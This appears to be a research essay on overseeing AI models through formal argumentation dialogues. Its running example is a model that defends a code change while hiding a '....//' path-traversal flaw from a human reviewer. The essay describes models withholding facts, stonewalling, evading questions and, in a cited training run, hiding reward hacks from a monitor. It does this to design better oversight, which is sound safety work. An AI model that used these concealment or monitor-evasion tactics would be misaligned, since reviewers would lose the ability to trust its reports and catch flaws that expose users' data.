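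An alarm triggered by these persuasion techniques would be useless because it would go off almost every time. The most common technique, "logical appeal", appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies. A reviewer who asks why the cleaning function is safe wants a logical appeal, and an honest answer would set off the alarm as easily as a misleading one. The techniques show that a reply could persuade someone, but a shift depends on how the reply affects the purpose of the conversation.

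A good detector might still help by making the reviewer more critical. De Wynter and Yuan also played recordings of the debates to three groups of five people. Those who didn't know AI was involved reported changing their position 62% of the time, compared with about 34% for those who knew one or both speakers were AI and 35% for those who also knew which. The groups were very small, and the warning was about the speaker, not the type of dialogue, but a flag such as "the model is now defending its answer" could have a similar effect.

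### Mixed conversations and selective silence

Even school lessons fit the typology only loosely. Rapanta and Christodoulou placed 42% of their sequences outside the argumentative types, mostly because they concerned classroom procedures. Another 10% were "affordances", which showed slight signs of a type but never achieved its goal. A teacher might ask for evidence, for example, but then leave the students no room to reason about it. A detector would have to classify such a sequence as a failed inquiry, a shift or just a clumsy lesson.

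Mixed conversations will produce false alarms, and these could easily outnumber the correct ones. In a hypothetical example, 5% of reviews contain an illicit shift, and a detector catches 80% of these but also flags 20% of the other reviews. In 1,000 reviews, it would raise 40 correct alarms and 190 false ones, so about one alarm in six would be correct. A reviewer who receives that many false alarms may stop reading the alarms.

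Intentions are even harder to observe. When the model asks the reviewer to name a customer who got out of the folder, it might be evading her challenge or trying to find out whether anyone has reported an attack. The commitment store can't show which. The fifth step avoids this problem because it is based on effects. Whatever the model intended, its question left her challenge unanswered, so she should return to the challenge.

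Selective silence is the most serious gap. Suppose the model had mentioned only the tests in move 7. It would still have told the reviewer that only the download function opens files, but no later statement would have exposed the mistake. With more careful wording, the model could avoid the false statement too. "The download function opens the files that customers request" is true and contradicts nothing, but it leaves out the preview page. Every move would be legal, and a detector that reads only the transcript has no access to evidence that nobody mentioned.

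The reviewer can make it riskier for the model to withhold a fact by asking questions that require a complete answer. If she asks for every route by which the change can open a file, an answer that omits the preview page is a false commitment, and she can check it by searching the code. She can also put the same question to a fresh copy of the model and compare the lists. Neither method distinguishes concealment from ignorance, and both require her to know roughly what kind of fact might be missing.

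### Training against a detector

A developer might penalise the model whenever a detector flags a shift. The model could then learn to avoid the flags while still making the shifts. Google observed a similar effect in a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a reward without doing the task as intended) also affected the model's written reasoning.

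*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This comparison supports Google's conclusion that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

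Anyone who counted only the mentions would have thought the model was improving. If hacks increased in proportion to the features associated with them, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

The run involved private reasoning, not a conversation with a reviewer, so it doesn't show how a model would respond to penalties for illicit shifts. But the same incentive would exist. A model penalised for refusing to attack its own claim might write "I looked for a counterexample and found none" without having looked. A model penalised for contradicting itself might make fewer commitments. Its transcripts would then contain fewer flags, and the reviewer would learn less from them.

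Some penalties would do less harm. A model that learns to give grounds when asked "why" at least gives the reviewer something to check, even if it learned this only to avoid a flag. A developer could also keep the detector out of training, use it only to evaluate finished models, and train the model by rewarding it for the flaws it finds. For example, the developer could plant a preview page that opens files without cleaning their names, and reward the model only if it reports the page, however it words the rest of its answer. But the developer can plant only flaws it already knows about, and a capable model might learn to recognise them.

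## Whether a formal dialogue ends

A model can follow every rule of a dialogue and still keep it going until the reviewer gives up. Whether a set of rules allows this is partly a mathematical question, and answering it requires an exact definition of a dialogue.

### Prakken's definition

Prakken defines a dialogue system by its purpose, its participants, a logic for their arguments, and the six parts in the table.

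| Part | What it contains | In the code review |
|---|---|---|
| Topic language | The propositions under discussion | "No file name gets out of the documents folder" |
| Communication language | The available moves | Claim, why, since, concede, retract |
| Context, K | Knowledge that nobody may dispute | How the programming language opens files |
| Effect rules | How each move changes the commitment stores | A claim adds a proposition to the speaker's store |
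| Protocol, P | Which moves are allowed next | After "why p?", give grounds for p or retract it |
| Outcome rules | The result | The model loses if it retracts its claim |

The protocol is a function P, where P(K, d) is the set of moves that a participant may make next after the dialogue so far, d. The dialogue has terminated when this set is empty. If a protocol always allows at least one more move, the dialogue never ends. Mackenzie's influential 1979 system has this gap because it defines neither an end nor an outcome.

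Suppose the model has claimed that no file name gets out of the documents folder, and the reviewer questions it:

1. She asks why no name gets out. The model answers that the cleaning function catches every dangerous name.
2. She asks why the function catches every dangerous name. The model answers that the tests would have exposed any name it missed.
3. She asks why the tests would have exposed it. The model answers that no name gets out of the folder.

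She can then ask her first question again. Mackenzie's system blocks the third answer, since a participant may not reassert a claim that the other is still challenging. But the model can instead answer that an experienced engineer wrote the tests. She can ask why that matters, and the exchange continues without going in a circle. According to Prakken, one can generally prove termination only if the participants must take their premises from the context or their own beliefs.

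### Finite beliefs and no repetition

*Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2003) proves that dialogues between two software agents end. Each agent has a finite set of beliefs, and the dialogue stops as soon as an agent repeats a move. Finite beliefs allow only finitely many different moves, so the agents eventually run out of new ones.

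This guarantee is weak on its own. An agent may assert any set of its beliefs, and n beliefs have 2ⁿ subsets, which is more than a billion for 30 beliefs. Parsons and colleagues get much lower limits from the detailed rules of each dialogue and from the agents' attitudes, which are standards for what an agent may assert or accept.

| Standard for a proposition p | Attitude when asserting | Attitude when accepting |
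|---|---|---|
| The agent has an argument for p | Confident | Credulous |
| It also has no stronger argument for "not p" | Careful | Cautious |
| Its argument for p withstands every counterargument it knows, if necessary with the help of other arguments that do | Thoughtful | Skeptical |

Even a confident agent needs an argument built from its own beliefs and what the other agent has said. The results therefore don't cover a model that makes up premises during the dialogue.

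In all three dialogues below, when one agent doubts an assertion, the other must give the premises for it, and the first accepts or challenges each in turn.

| Dialogue | How it runs | Maximum length grows in proportion to |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | A asks whether p is true. B asserts "p", "not p" or "unknown", and A examines the answer. | The number of B's beliefs |
| Inquiry | The agents take turns adding steps such as "if q, then p" to a proof, and examine each step. | The number of beliefs they have between them |
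| Persuasion | A asserts p. B accepts it, challenges it or asserts "not p", and they examine the grounds. | The size of the larger set of beliefs |

A short dialogue can still take a lot of computation. Parsons and colleagues show that deciding whether any consistent argument for p exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and so is deciding whether an argument has a counterargument against one of its premises. Such a problem would remain as hard as the hardest problems in NP (the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check) even if answers to all NP problems were available instantly. Simpler logical languages would reduce the computation, but they can express less.

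Forcing dialogues to end also cuts some short. Suppose one model in an inquiry knows two conditions that would each make the download feature safe: the cleaning function repeats until no "../" is left, or the program checks the final path. A second model knows that the program checks the final path, so together they have a proof. But if the first model mentions only the first condition, the dialogue ends without one. Parsons and colleagues offer a revised protocol in which an agent lists every such condition it knows, or passes if it has nothing to add, and two passes in a row end the inquiry. With this protocol, the models would find the proof in the example, although they could still miss others.

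The effect on persuasion is worse. Prakken replays the argument about Paul's car under the persuasion protocol. Paul claims that the car is safe, and Olga has to claim that it isn't, because she has an argument for that. Since Paul may not repeat himself, he can only ask why. They then discuss Olga's newspaper reports until she has nothing new to say, and the dialogue ends without agreement and without Paul getting a chance to mention the airbag.

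### Relevance, agreement and round limits

Another way to shorten dialogues is to allow only moves that affect the result. Prakken (2005), in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, labels every claim, challenge and argument as "in" or "out". A move is in if the other side has conceded it or if every attack on it is out, so a move that nobody has attacked is in. The proponent is currently winning if the opening claim is in. A move is relevant if it changes the status of that claim.

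This rule would stop the model from praising the layout of its code when the reviewer has asked about file names. It wouldn't stop the chain of "why?" questions, because each question puts the model's claim out and each answer puts it back in, which makes them all relevant. If the chain went on forever, it would have no definite winner, because labelling all the questions in and all the answers out would satisfy Prakken's definition, and so would the reverse.

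Requiring relevance also has the drawback that a participant can't present two independent attacks in one turn, because she must stop as soon as she has changed the outcome. Prakken defines a weaker rule that allows both attacks.

He doubts that formal proofs of termination have much practical value. Participants can learn from each other, consult a database or ask somebody else, so they rarely run out of arguments. Real dialogues often end because the participants agree to stop. This works well when both want an answer, but a participant who benefits from delay can refuse to stop until the other gets tired.

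A limit on the number of turns can end a dialogue without the participants' agreement. Walton and Krabbe used one in their 1995 system for persuasion. But the dialogue may reach the limit before anyone has conceded or retracted the main claim. Prakken's worked example of their system stops after four turns with no winner.

### Stonewalling

A participant stonewalls by making moves that only put off defeat. In Prakken's 2005 system, the easiest way to do this is to challenge the premises of every new argument. A critic model could use this tactic to delay a safe change, since a one-word "why?" may need a page to answer well. The model defending a flawed change could stonewall by producing a new reason whenever an old one fails.

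Prakken suggests two remedies for endless challenges. One is to add a context, a set of statements nobody may dispute, so that a chain of questions ends when it reaches one of them. A software team's context could include the results of tests that the reviewer has run herself. It should not include "the cleaning function catches every dangerous name", because nobody could then dispute the main claim.

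The other remedy is to let a neutral third party reverse the burden of proof. After several challenges, the reviewer could require the critic to argue that the function misses a particular name. When the model defending the change makes a similar demand, it is avoiding her question, but a neutral third party has nothing to gain from the shift. Even so, this remedy can silence a reasonable doubt, because a critic may have good grounds to question how the other company's server rewrites file names but be unable to show that the rewriting is dangerous.

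Baroni, Cerutti and colleagues (2013), in *Automata for Infinite Argumentation Structures*, warn that exchanges may never end when self-interested agents argue without shared information or central coordination. They cite a proof that, if such a system is sufficiently open, no algorithm is guaranteed to settle which arguments stand. Methods that settle this usually assume a fixed number of agents, a central coordinator, or a duty to reveal the full structure of each argument. In oversight, the reviewer can impose all three conditions by choosing the models, running the dialogue herself and requiring every premise in writing.

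### Infinite dialogue trees

Some disputes go on even when neither side stonewalls, because each side has one argument and each argument defeats the other. *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation* (Ho and Schlobach, 2025) studies such disputes in databases that contain contradictions. Its dialogues explain an answer by building a tree, with the claim at the root, attacks on the claim below it, and replies to those attacks below them.

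The two models made untested claims about the other company's server, one that it leaves file names unchanged and the other that it rewrites them. The tree for these claims alternates between "unchanged" and "rewritten" forever.

Whether the first claim passes depends on the test for acceptance:

- *Credulous acceptance* requires the claim to belong to a consistent set of arguments that answers every attack on it. "Unchanged" answers "rewritten" at every level of the tree, so the claim passes. The opposite claim passes too. The tree can be infinite, but Ho and Schlobach avoid following it forever by not counting a repeated argument as new.
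- *Grounded acceptance* allows only what Prakken's method for John's train counted as settled: the arguments that nobody attacks and any that these defend. Every line of defence must end in an unattacked argument after finitely many steps, so the tree must be finite. Neither claim about the server passes.

A reviewer who needs to establish safety should use the grounded test, because the credulous test would let her accept either model's claim. A ban on repetition would end the dispute after two moves but give her no reason to believe either model. Baroni and colleagues report that a rule against reusing premises similarly reduces the chicken-and-egg dispute to two arguments and leaves it unresolved.

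The search for an argument can also loop before anyone attacks the argument. Suppose a database contains the fact P and the rules "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P". A program that works backwards may try to derive P from Q, Q from P, and so on, without ever using the fact P. Ho and Schlobach therefore guarantee finding every accepted answer only when the rules contain no such circles.

### Stopping when no answer could change the outcome

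An inquiry can stop before asking every possible question if the remaining answers can no longer change the outcome. Researchers call this condition *stability*. *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (2020) defines it using a set of rules, the facts known so far, the questions still open and a topic. The situation is stable if the topic has the same status under every set of facts that further answers could produce.

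The Dutch police use this idea to handle the complaints they receive about online trade fraud, about 40,000 a year. *Estimating Stability for Efficient Argument-based Inquiry* (Odekerken, Borg and Bex) describes a program that reads each complaint and asks further questions only if it lacks the information to decide whether the person is a victim of fraud. *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023) lists this program among four police applications that Odekerken describes, along with a tool for classifying fraudulent web shops.

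An earlier volume, *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022), sets out a similar procedure for decisions in which a human analyst takes part:

1. The program reaches a provisional conclusion from the known facts.
2. It checks whether any further information could change that conclusion. If not, the conclusion is final.
3. Otherwise, it identifies the uncertainties that could make a difference, and the analyst investigates them.
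4. The program repeats the process with the new findings, unless the analyst decides to stop.

Checking for stability is hard in general. Odekerken lists it as coNP-complete: one set of answers that changes the conclusion is enough to prove instability, but there is no known quick way to rule out every such set. Finding the relevant questions is harder still, at Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The police therefore use a faster approximation. It never labels an unstable case stable, but it sometimes misses a stable one. As a result, people may have to answer unnecessary questions, but the mistakes don't end an inquiry too early.

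*Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025) adds the concept of strong relevance. An uncertainty is strongly relevant if it must be resolved on every route to a stable result, so it would be sensible to investigate these uncertainties first.

Suppose the code review team has written down ten questions and rejects a change if any answer reveals a flaw. Once the reviewer has used "....//" to open another customer's invoice, rejection is stable and she can skip the other nine questions. Approval becomes stable only after all ten answers are favourable. Refuting the claim "no security flaw" differs from proving it in the same way.

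A conclusion is stable only relative to the list. The police can write down most of what matters about a fraudulent sale, but nobody can list every way to attack a program. If the team has never heard of the "....//" attack, all ten of its questions may get favourable answers even though the program has the flaw. The method also assumes each answer is true, so a false answer can make the wrong conclusion stable.

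### The verdict at the limit

Language models have no finite stock of beliefs to exhaust. They can keep producing new sentences, and a rule against repetition does little to stop them because they can reword old ones. A model with a limited output can write only finitely many replies, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 tokens. Prakken warned in 2005 that self-interested software would explore every possibility to avoid losing.

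A budget of rounds, words, time or money must therefore end the dialogue. A judge could also stop once the evidence reaches a chosen threshold, but she would still need a budget in case it never does. Experiments on oversight already use budgets, usually a fixed number of turns. Michael and colleagues penalised the judge for extra rounds, which discouraged her from prolonging the session, but they didn't penalise a consultant for wasting it.

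A budget guarantees an end, but somebody has to decide the verdict when it runs out. Prakken's "in" and "out" labels give a verdict at any moment, but that verdict can depend on who speaks last. If the model opens with its claim and the reviewer answers each of its moves with "why?", the claim is "out" after 20 moves and "in" after 21. It would be better to choose the verdict for an exhausted budget deliberately.

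The table compares three choices using invented numbers. Suppose 30 reviews reach the limit undecided. Six of the changes have a flaw like the one that "....//" exploits, and 24 are safe. A judge forced to choose gets 60% of each group right.

| Verdict at the limit | Who gains from delay | Flawed changes merged | Safe changes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject by default | A critic that wants the change rejected | 0 | 24 |
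| Accept by default | The model defending the change | 6 | 0 |
| The judge must choose | Whichever side looks better when time runs out | 2.4 on average | 9.6 on average |

Rejecting by default does the least harm if merging a flawed change is more than six times as bad as blocking a safe one. Accepting by default does the least harm if merging a flawed change is less than about 2.7 times as bad, and a forced choice does the least harm between these values. A team that stores customers' invoices would probably put this ratio well above six.

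These numbers hold only if the models behave the same way under every rule, which is unlikely if their rewards depend on the verdict. Under default acceptance, a model defending a flawed change could give long, harmless answers until the budget is gone, so more of the undecided changes would be flawed. A critic could block a safe change under default rejection by challenging every premise. That is a real drawback, but the reviewer can see that the change is blocked and reopen the review, whereas a flaw merged by default may go unnoticed until someone exploits it. The team could also discourage stalling by not rewarding the critic for rejections caused only by the time limit.

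Forcing the judge to choose hides how little she knows, because the record then shows a verdict on a question that is still open. In an inquiry, she should record that the evidence is insufficient. The change then stays unmerged, as it would under default rejection, but nobody will later mistake the result for proof of a flaw.

Default rejection isn't always the cautious option. If the change would fix a security flaw in the code now in use, every extra round leaves customers' documents exposed for longer. Before the review starts, the team should decide what will happen to the service if time runs out. For example, it could switch downloads off until the reviewer reaches a verdict.

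## What honest participants can establish

Theorists can prove that a formal dialogue makes full use of what its participants believe. They do this by comparing its outcome with what a single imaginary agent would conclude if it held everyone's beliefs. No theorem can guarantee that the outcome is true, even when the dialogue ends on time, because some of those beliefs may be false.

A dialogue is *sound* if an agent that held all the participants' beliefs would agree with everything the dialogue establishes. It is *complete* if it establishes everything on the topic that the agent would conclude. In the earlier inquiry, for example, two models each knew one of the two facts behind the "....//" attack. An agent that knew both facts would reject the claim that no file name gets out of the documents folder. A dialogue that accepts the claim is unsound, and a search for flaws that never brings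 the two facts together is incomplete.

*An Inquiry Dialogue System* (Black and Hunter, 2009) proves both properties for inquiries between two software agents. The dialogues work as a directed search in which the agents share only beliefs that could be relevant. Sharing all their beliefs would be simpler, but in medicine, the field Black and Hunter had in mind, it may violate privacy or take too many resources.

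### Attack, defeat and warrant

Black and Hunter adapt their logic from a system by García and Simari for a single agent whose information may be inconsistent. Each belief is a fact or an "if–then" rule, and has a preference level, with level 1 the most preferred. The level might depend on the source, so that an established clinical guideline outranks a small trial. In a code review, the result of a test the reviewer has run could have level 1, and a model's general impression level 3.

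An argument is a smallest consistent set of beliefs from which its claim follows. Its level is that of its least preferred belief. Argument A attacks argument B if A's claim contradicts B's claim or anything B relies on to reach it. If B′ is the part of B that A contradicts, A defeats B when

level(A) ≤ level(B′).

The defeat is *proper* if A's level is strictly lower (more preferred) and *blocking* if the levels are equal.

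A defeater may have defeaters of its own, so Black and Hunter arrange the arguments in a *dialectical tree*, with the argument in question at the root and each argument's defeaters directly below it. Along any line of the tree, each side must stay consistent, nobody may repeat an argument or part of one, and only a proper defeater can answer a blocking one.

Evaluation starts at the bottom of the tree and moves up, as with Prakken's "in" and "out" labels. An argument is undefeated unless an undefeated argument is directly below it. The root argument is *warranted* if it is undefeated.

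This test is cautious. If the two models make opposite claims about the other company's server and the claims have the same level, each claim blocks the other and neither is warranted. Neither claim passed the grounded test either.

### Two kinds of inquiry

Black and Hunter define two kinds of inquiry. In an *argument inquiry*, the topic is a rule, such as "if p and q, then r", and the agents look together for arguments for p, q and r. If one of them knows another rule that leads to p, it can open a further argument inquiry inside the first. The outcome is every argument for p, q or r that follows from the two commitment stores, whether or not a counterargument defeats it.

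In a *warrant inquiry*, the agents build a dialectical tree to find out whether an argument survives. The first argument either agent asserts for the topic becomes the root. They may then assert only arguments that change the tree, but they can open argument inquiries to build counterarguments together.

The agents have three moves: open a dialogue, assert an argument and close. A dialogue ends when both close in succession. Asserting an argument adds its premises to the speaker's commitment store, and nobody can retract anything. The record is therefore cumulative, as Walton's ideal inquiry requires. An early mistake still need not decide the outcome, because a later counterargument can defeat it.

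A protocol usually allows several moves, so each agent also needs a strategy for choosing one. Under the *exhaustive strategy*, an agent does the following on each turn:

1. If it can build a permitted argument from its own beliefs and the other agent's commitments, it asserts one.
2. Otherwise, if it knows a rule about which it may open an argument inquiry, it opens one.
3. Otherwise, it closes.

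Black and Hunter illustrate this with a simplified medical case. A surgeon's agent has one rule that a patient with non-cyclical breast pain should have a mammogram (level 3) and another that a pregnant patient should not (level 1). The patient's agent has three facts: she has breast pain (level 1), the pain is non-cyclical (level 1), and she is pregnant (level 2).

| Moves | What the agents do | State of the tree |
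|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The surgeon's agent opens a warrant inquiry into "she should have a mammogram". The patient's agent has no argument and offers to close. | Empty |
| 3–9 | The surgeon's agent opens an argument inquiry about the first rule. The patient's agent asserts the pain and its type, and the surgeon's agent combines them with the rule. | An argument for a mammogram, at level 3, is the root |
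| 10 | The patient's agent offers to close the warrant inquiry. | Unchanged |
| 11–15 | The surgeon's agent opens an argument inquiry about the second rule. The patient's agent asserts the pregnancy, and the surgeon's agent combines it with the rule. | An argument against a mammogram, at level 2, defeats the root |
| 16–17 | Both agents close. | The argument for a mammogram is not warranted |

Neither agent could have built either argument alone. At move 10, the patient's agent would have ended the dialogue without mentioning the pregnancy, because it didn't know the rule that makes pregnancy relevant. The pregnancy came up only because the other agent knew the rule and opened an inquiry about it.

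### What the theorems guarantee

If both agents follow the exhaustive strategy, every dialogue ends. Black and Hunter prove that an argument inquiry then finds exactly the relevant arguments that someone could build from the agents' pooled beliefs. A warrant inquiry produces the same dialectical tree that the pooled beliefs would produce for the same root, so the root gets the same status. Both results hold however the beliefs are divided between the agents.

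An argument inquiry is sound as long as the agents are sincere, meaning that they assert only what follows from their own beliefs and each other's commitments. Nothing from outside their pooled beliefs can then enter the record. For the inquiry to be complete, the agents must also be exhaustive, since a belief that one of them withholds may be the missing premise of an argument. A warrant inquiry needs exhaustive agents even to be sound, because an argument can look warranted when nobody has mentioned its defeater.

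Earlier inquiry protocols were incomplete. Black and Hunter note that one by Amgoud, Maudet, Parsons and Wooldridge can end without producing an argument even though the participants' pooled beliefs contain one. The same failure occurred when a model mentioned only one of two conditions, either of which would make the download feature safe. Under the exhaustive strategy, that model must open an inquiry about each relevant rule before it moves to close the dialogue, so both conditions come up. McBurney and Parsons's inquiry protocol has a different gap, since its agents can exchange finished arguments but can't build one together.

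Black and Hunter's completeness result for warrant inquiries covers only the argument at the root. Suppose the models first assert that the feature is safe because the cleaning function catches every dangerous name, and the "....//" attack defeats this argument. If the program also checks the final path, the pooled beliefs contain a second argument for safety that the attack doesn't defeat. The dialogue can still end without a warrant, because the second argument doesn't defend the first. This mistake blocks a safe change rather than approving a flawed one, so a missing warrant doesn't prove that the change is flawed.

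The exhaustive strategy can also fill the tree with arguments that don't affect the result. *A Generative Framework for Argumentation-Based Inquiry Dialogues* (Black, 2006) defines a second strategy that often produces a smaller tree and is also sound and complete.

The pooled beliefs may still be false. If both models believe that the cleaning function catches every dangerous name, and neither knows of a counterexample, a sound and complete dialogue will reproduce their mistake. Pooling can even make the result worse, since one model's false belief may defeat the other's correct argument. Black and Hunter similarly acknowledge that when a medical student discusses a diagnosis with a consultant, the best benchmark might be what the consultant would conclude without the student's beliefs.

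Preference levels help only if somebody assigns them well. A model that gave level 1 to all its own premises would be hard to defeat, so the reviewer should assign the levels herself.

### An argument that survives through silence

A small example shows how much depends on the exhaustive strategy. Let the letters stand for these statements:

- a: the cleaning function catches every dangerous name.
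- b: the function turns "....//" into "../".
- c: no file name gets out of the documents folder.

Agent 1 believes a (level 2) and "a implies c". Agent 2 believes b and "b implies not a" (both level 1). Agent 1 can therefore argue for c, and agent 2 for "not a". Agent 2's argument has level 1 and contradicts a, which has level 2, so it properly defeats the argument for c. Agent 1 can't defend its argument by insisting on a, because a belief at level 2 can't defeat an argument at level 1. The level of "a implies c" makes no difference, because agent 2 attacks a.

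| Step | If agent 2 discloses everything | If agent 2 stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 opens a warrant inquiry into c | The same |
| 2 | Agent 2 has no argument for c and offers to close | The same |
| 3 | Agent 1 asserts its argument for c | The same |
| 4 | Agent 2 asserts its argument for "not a" | Agent 2 offers to close |
| 5 | Agent 1 has no defeater, and nothing later changes the result | Agent 1 closes |
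| Outcome | The argument for c is not warranted | The argument for c is warranted |

Every move in the silent version is legal, because the protocol always allows an agent to close. Every statement is also sincere, because agent 1 believes what it asserted and agent 2 asserted nothing. Yet the dialogue gives a warrant to an argument that the pooled beliefs defeat. Silence can also make the dialogue reject an argument that the pooled beliefs support, as would happen if agent 1 had a good answer to an attack but withheld it.

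Agent 2 broke the strategy but not the protocol. A reviewer can check whether agents followed the protocol, because it refers only to public moves, but not whether they followed the strategy, which depends on their private beliefs. The silent transcript would look the same if agent 2 had never heard of "....//".

Black and Hunter's inquiry protocol resembles one that Prakken designed for persuasion. The main difference they see is in how participants choose among the legal moves. Agents in an inquiry put forward everything that might affect the outcome, whereas agents in a persuasion dialogue choose what will help them convince the other side. A developer therefore can't turn two models into inquirers just by giving them the rules of an inquiry. In the experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, for example, the critic followed its reward over its instructions.

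### Guarantees about what the participants said

A weaker benchmark avoids private beliefs by asking only whether the conclusion follows from what the participants said. Prakken (2001), in *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation*, uses it for disputes between a proponent and an opponent, who can add new information at any time. He defines two properties:

- A protocol is *sound* if, whenever the proponent wins, the statements made so far support a successful defence of the opening argument against every attack they make possible.
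- It is *fair* if, once the statements support such a defence, the proponent can go on to win as long as nobody adds new information.

Fairness is Prakken's version of completeness. A program could guarantee both properties by calculating the winner from all the statements at each stage. Prakken prefers to determine the winner from the moves themselves, partly because participants would find this easier to follow. Under his rule, a participant wins when the other has no legal reply left that uses only the information already given.

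This natural rule fails if each participant may answer a move only once. In the code review, a dispute might run as follows:

1. The proponent argues that the feature is safe because the cleaning function deletes "../" wherever it occurs.
2. The opponent objects that a long name could trap the function in an endless loop and take down the service.
3. The proponent replies that this can't happen, since the function goes through each name only once.

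In the third move, the proponent reveals the fact that makes the "....//" attack possible. But the opponent has already used her one reply to the first move, so the proponent wins even though its own statements undermine its argument. Prakken shows that protocols can also fail if they let participants return to earlier moves only when those moves are on the current line of argument.

Prakken's solution is a *liberal dispute*, in which a participant may reply to any earlier move as long as the reply changes whether the opening argument currently stands. The opponent could then go back to the first move and present the attack. Prakken proves that liberal disputes are sound and fair. However, participants may jump between topics, which makes the dispute harder to follow.

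Prakken leaves open whether "what the participants said" includes unstated arguments that follow from their statements. In some civil court cases, arguments that neither party has stated don't count. A security review should count them, since an attacker can use a flaw even if nobody mentioned it.

Even so, a liberal dispute would not expose agent 2's silence. If agent 1 argues for c and agent 2 doesn't answer, agent 1's argument is the only one on record, and nothing in it supports an attack. The dispute is sound by Prakken's definition, even though the agents' pooled beliefs defeat c.

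#### Building a shared framework

Fan and Toni (2014), in *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*, prove similar results without limiting them to one type of dialogue. In assumption-based argumentation, an argument rests on rules and on assumptions, and someone can attack an assumption by proving its contrary. The two participants take turns adding these pieces to a shared framework or passing.

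The claim is acceptable in this framework if the dialogue meets certain conditions. The main ones are that:

- the participants have used every rule, assumption and contrary on record wherever the protocol allows it;
- the side defending the claim has answered every complete counterargument;
- that side never relies on an assumption that it attacks elsewhere.

If the dialogue also keeps to one way of defending the claim, these conditions guarantee grounded acceptance, the stricter of the two tests described earlier. Other versions guarantee credulous acceptance or an intermediate standard called ideal acceptance.

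These results hold even if participants are dishonest. Fan and Toni let participants make up rules, because the theorems concern only what follows from the record. They also use "exhaustive" more narrowly than Black and Hunter: participants must make full use of what is already on record, but they may withhold other information. A reviewer can check all this from the transcript, but she learns only that the claim follows from the models' statements.

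Fan and Toni's main example comes from the film *Twelve Angry Men*. Two jurors discuss whether a boy accused of murder is innocent, and they assume he is unless someone proves his guilt. Testimony from either of two witnesses would prove it, if believable. The jurors dismiss the first witness because the second contradicts him, and the second because of poor eyesight. Nobody can attack these replies, so "the boy is innocent" passes even the grounded test.

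The reasoning is odd, because the jurors use the second witness to discredit the first and then reject the second witness too. Their rule allows this because it makes the first witness unbelievable whenever the second contradicts him, whether or not the second is believable. If the rule also required the second to be believable, the second witness's poor eyesight would remove the only objection to the first, so the first witness's evidence would stand and the claim of innocence would fail. The theorem holds for either version of the rule, so it doesn't determine which one the jurors should use.

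Any oversight method based on these theorems would face the same problem, because someone must first translate ordinary language into formal arguments. If a language model did this for a code review, it could leave out a condition, as the jurors' rule does, and the resulting proof would be correct but about the wrong argument.

### Arguments with unstated premises

Translation is even harder when speakers leave out part of an argument. Philosophers call such an argument an *enthymeme*, and Paul's "safe since it has an airbag" was one. Listeners who fill the gap differently from the speaker may answer an argument the speaker didn't make.

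*A Sound and Complete Dialogue System for Handling Misunderstandings* (Xydis, Hampson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a conversation. Alice has found a job and says she can eat at a restaurant today. Bob objects that she can't afford it because she owes money. Alice replies that she has made a deal with her creditors.

Alice seems to have won until they explain what they meant. She thought Bob was talking about her bills, but he meant that she has to repay Kate today. The deal with her creditors doesn't affect that debt, so Bob's objection stands.

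Xydis and colleagues add moves that expose such misunderstandings. One participant can ask what the other intended by an argument, and the other must state it in full. A participant can also ask what the other took an earlier argument to mean, then confirm or correct the answer. The system then updates the status of each move. In the example, Alice's original argument is rejected once Bob explains which debt he meant.

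According to Xydis and colleagues, the status of the moves matches the status of the arguments that can be built from the moves' contents, provided that participants are honest and make every available move. They omit the proof for lack of space. Their benchmark is again what the participants said rather than everything they believe.

The reviewer could use the same questions. If the model defends the download feature by saying that all the tests pass, she can ask what conclusion that reply is meant to support. The full argument might include the premise that the tests cover every dangerous name. She can't be sure that this premise was part of the model's argument before she asked. Xydis and colleagues allow for dishonest participants whose intended argument doesn't match the fragment they first gave, so a model could invent a better argument after the question. But it would then have stated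 the premise, and she could test it with "....//".

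## Guarantees against a dishonest participant

An inquiry that is sound for honest models can go wrong if one of them withholds an attack, as agent 2 did. Cooperative oversight methods have the same weakness, and Jiang and colleagues assume that their models reason reliably. If a model may be lying, the reviewer needs a guarantee that holds whatever the model says or leaves out.

Computer scientists have studied such guarantees since the 1980s as *interactive proofs*. A powerful party, the prover, tries to convince a weaker one, the verifier, that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions, often chosen at random, and then accepts or rejects the claim. Two properties matter:

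- *Soundness against a dishonest prover*: if the claim is false, the verifier accepts it with probability at most δ, whatever the prover does.
- *Completeness*: if the claim is true and the prover defends it honestly, the verifier accepts it with probability at least 1 − γ.

If soundness is judged by the participants' shared beliefs, two models with the same false belief can soundly reach a false conclusion. Soundness against a dishonest prover is judged by whether the verdict is correct, so the verifier needs some way to test the claim that doesn't depend on the prover's word.

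### Choosing which arguments to reveal

In *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (2013), Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues study how a proponent and an opponent choose which arguments to reveal in a game. Both players know the same facts, and each also has private rules of the form "if p, then q". Once a player uses a rule, the other can use it too. If two rules lead to opposite conclusions and neither outranks the other, neither conclusion stands.

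Revealing an argument can backfire. In one example, a murder suspect explains that the ID card found at the scene had been stolen from him. He later adds that he was at facility A at the time. But facility A admits nobody without an ID card, so his alibi contradicts his explanation.

The proponent in the code review harmed its own case in the same way when it revealed that the cleaning function makes only one pass, which is the premise the "....//" attack depends on. In another example by Governatori and colleagues, the proponent wins only by revealing everything, because one of its rules blocks the opponent's counterargument, so no simple policy of saying more or saying less works every time.

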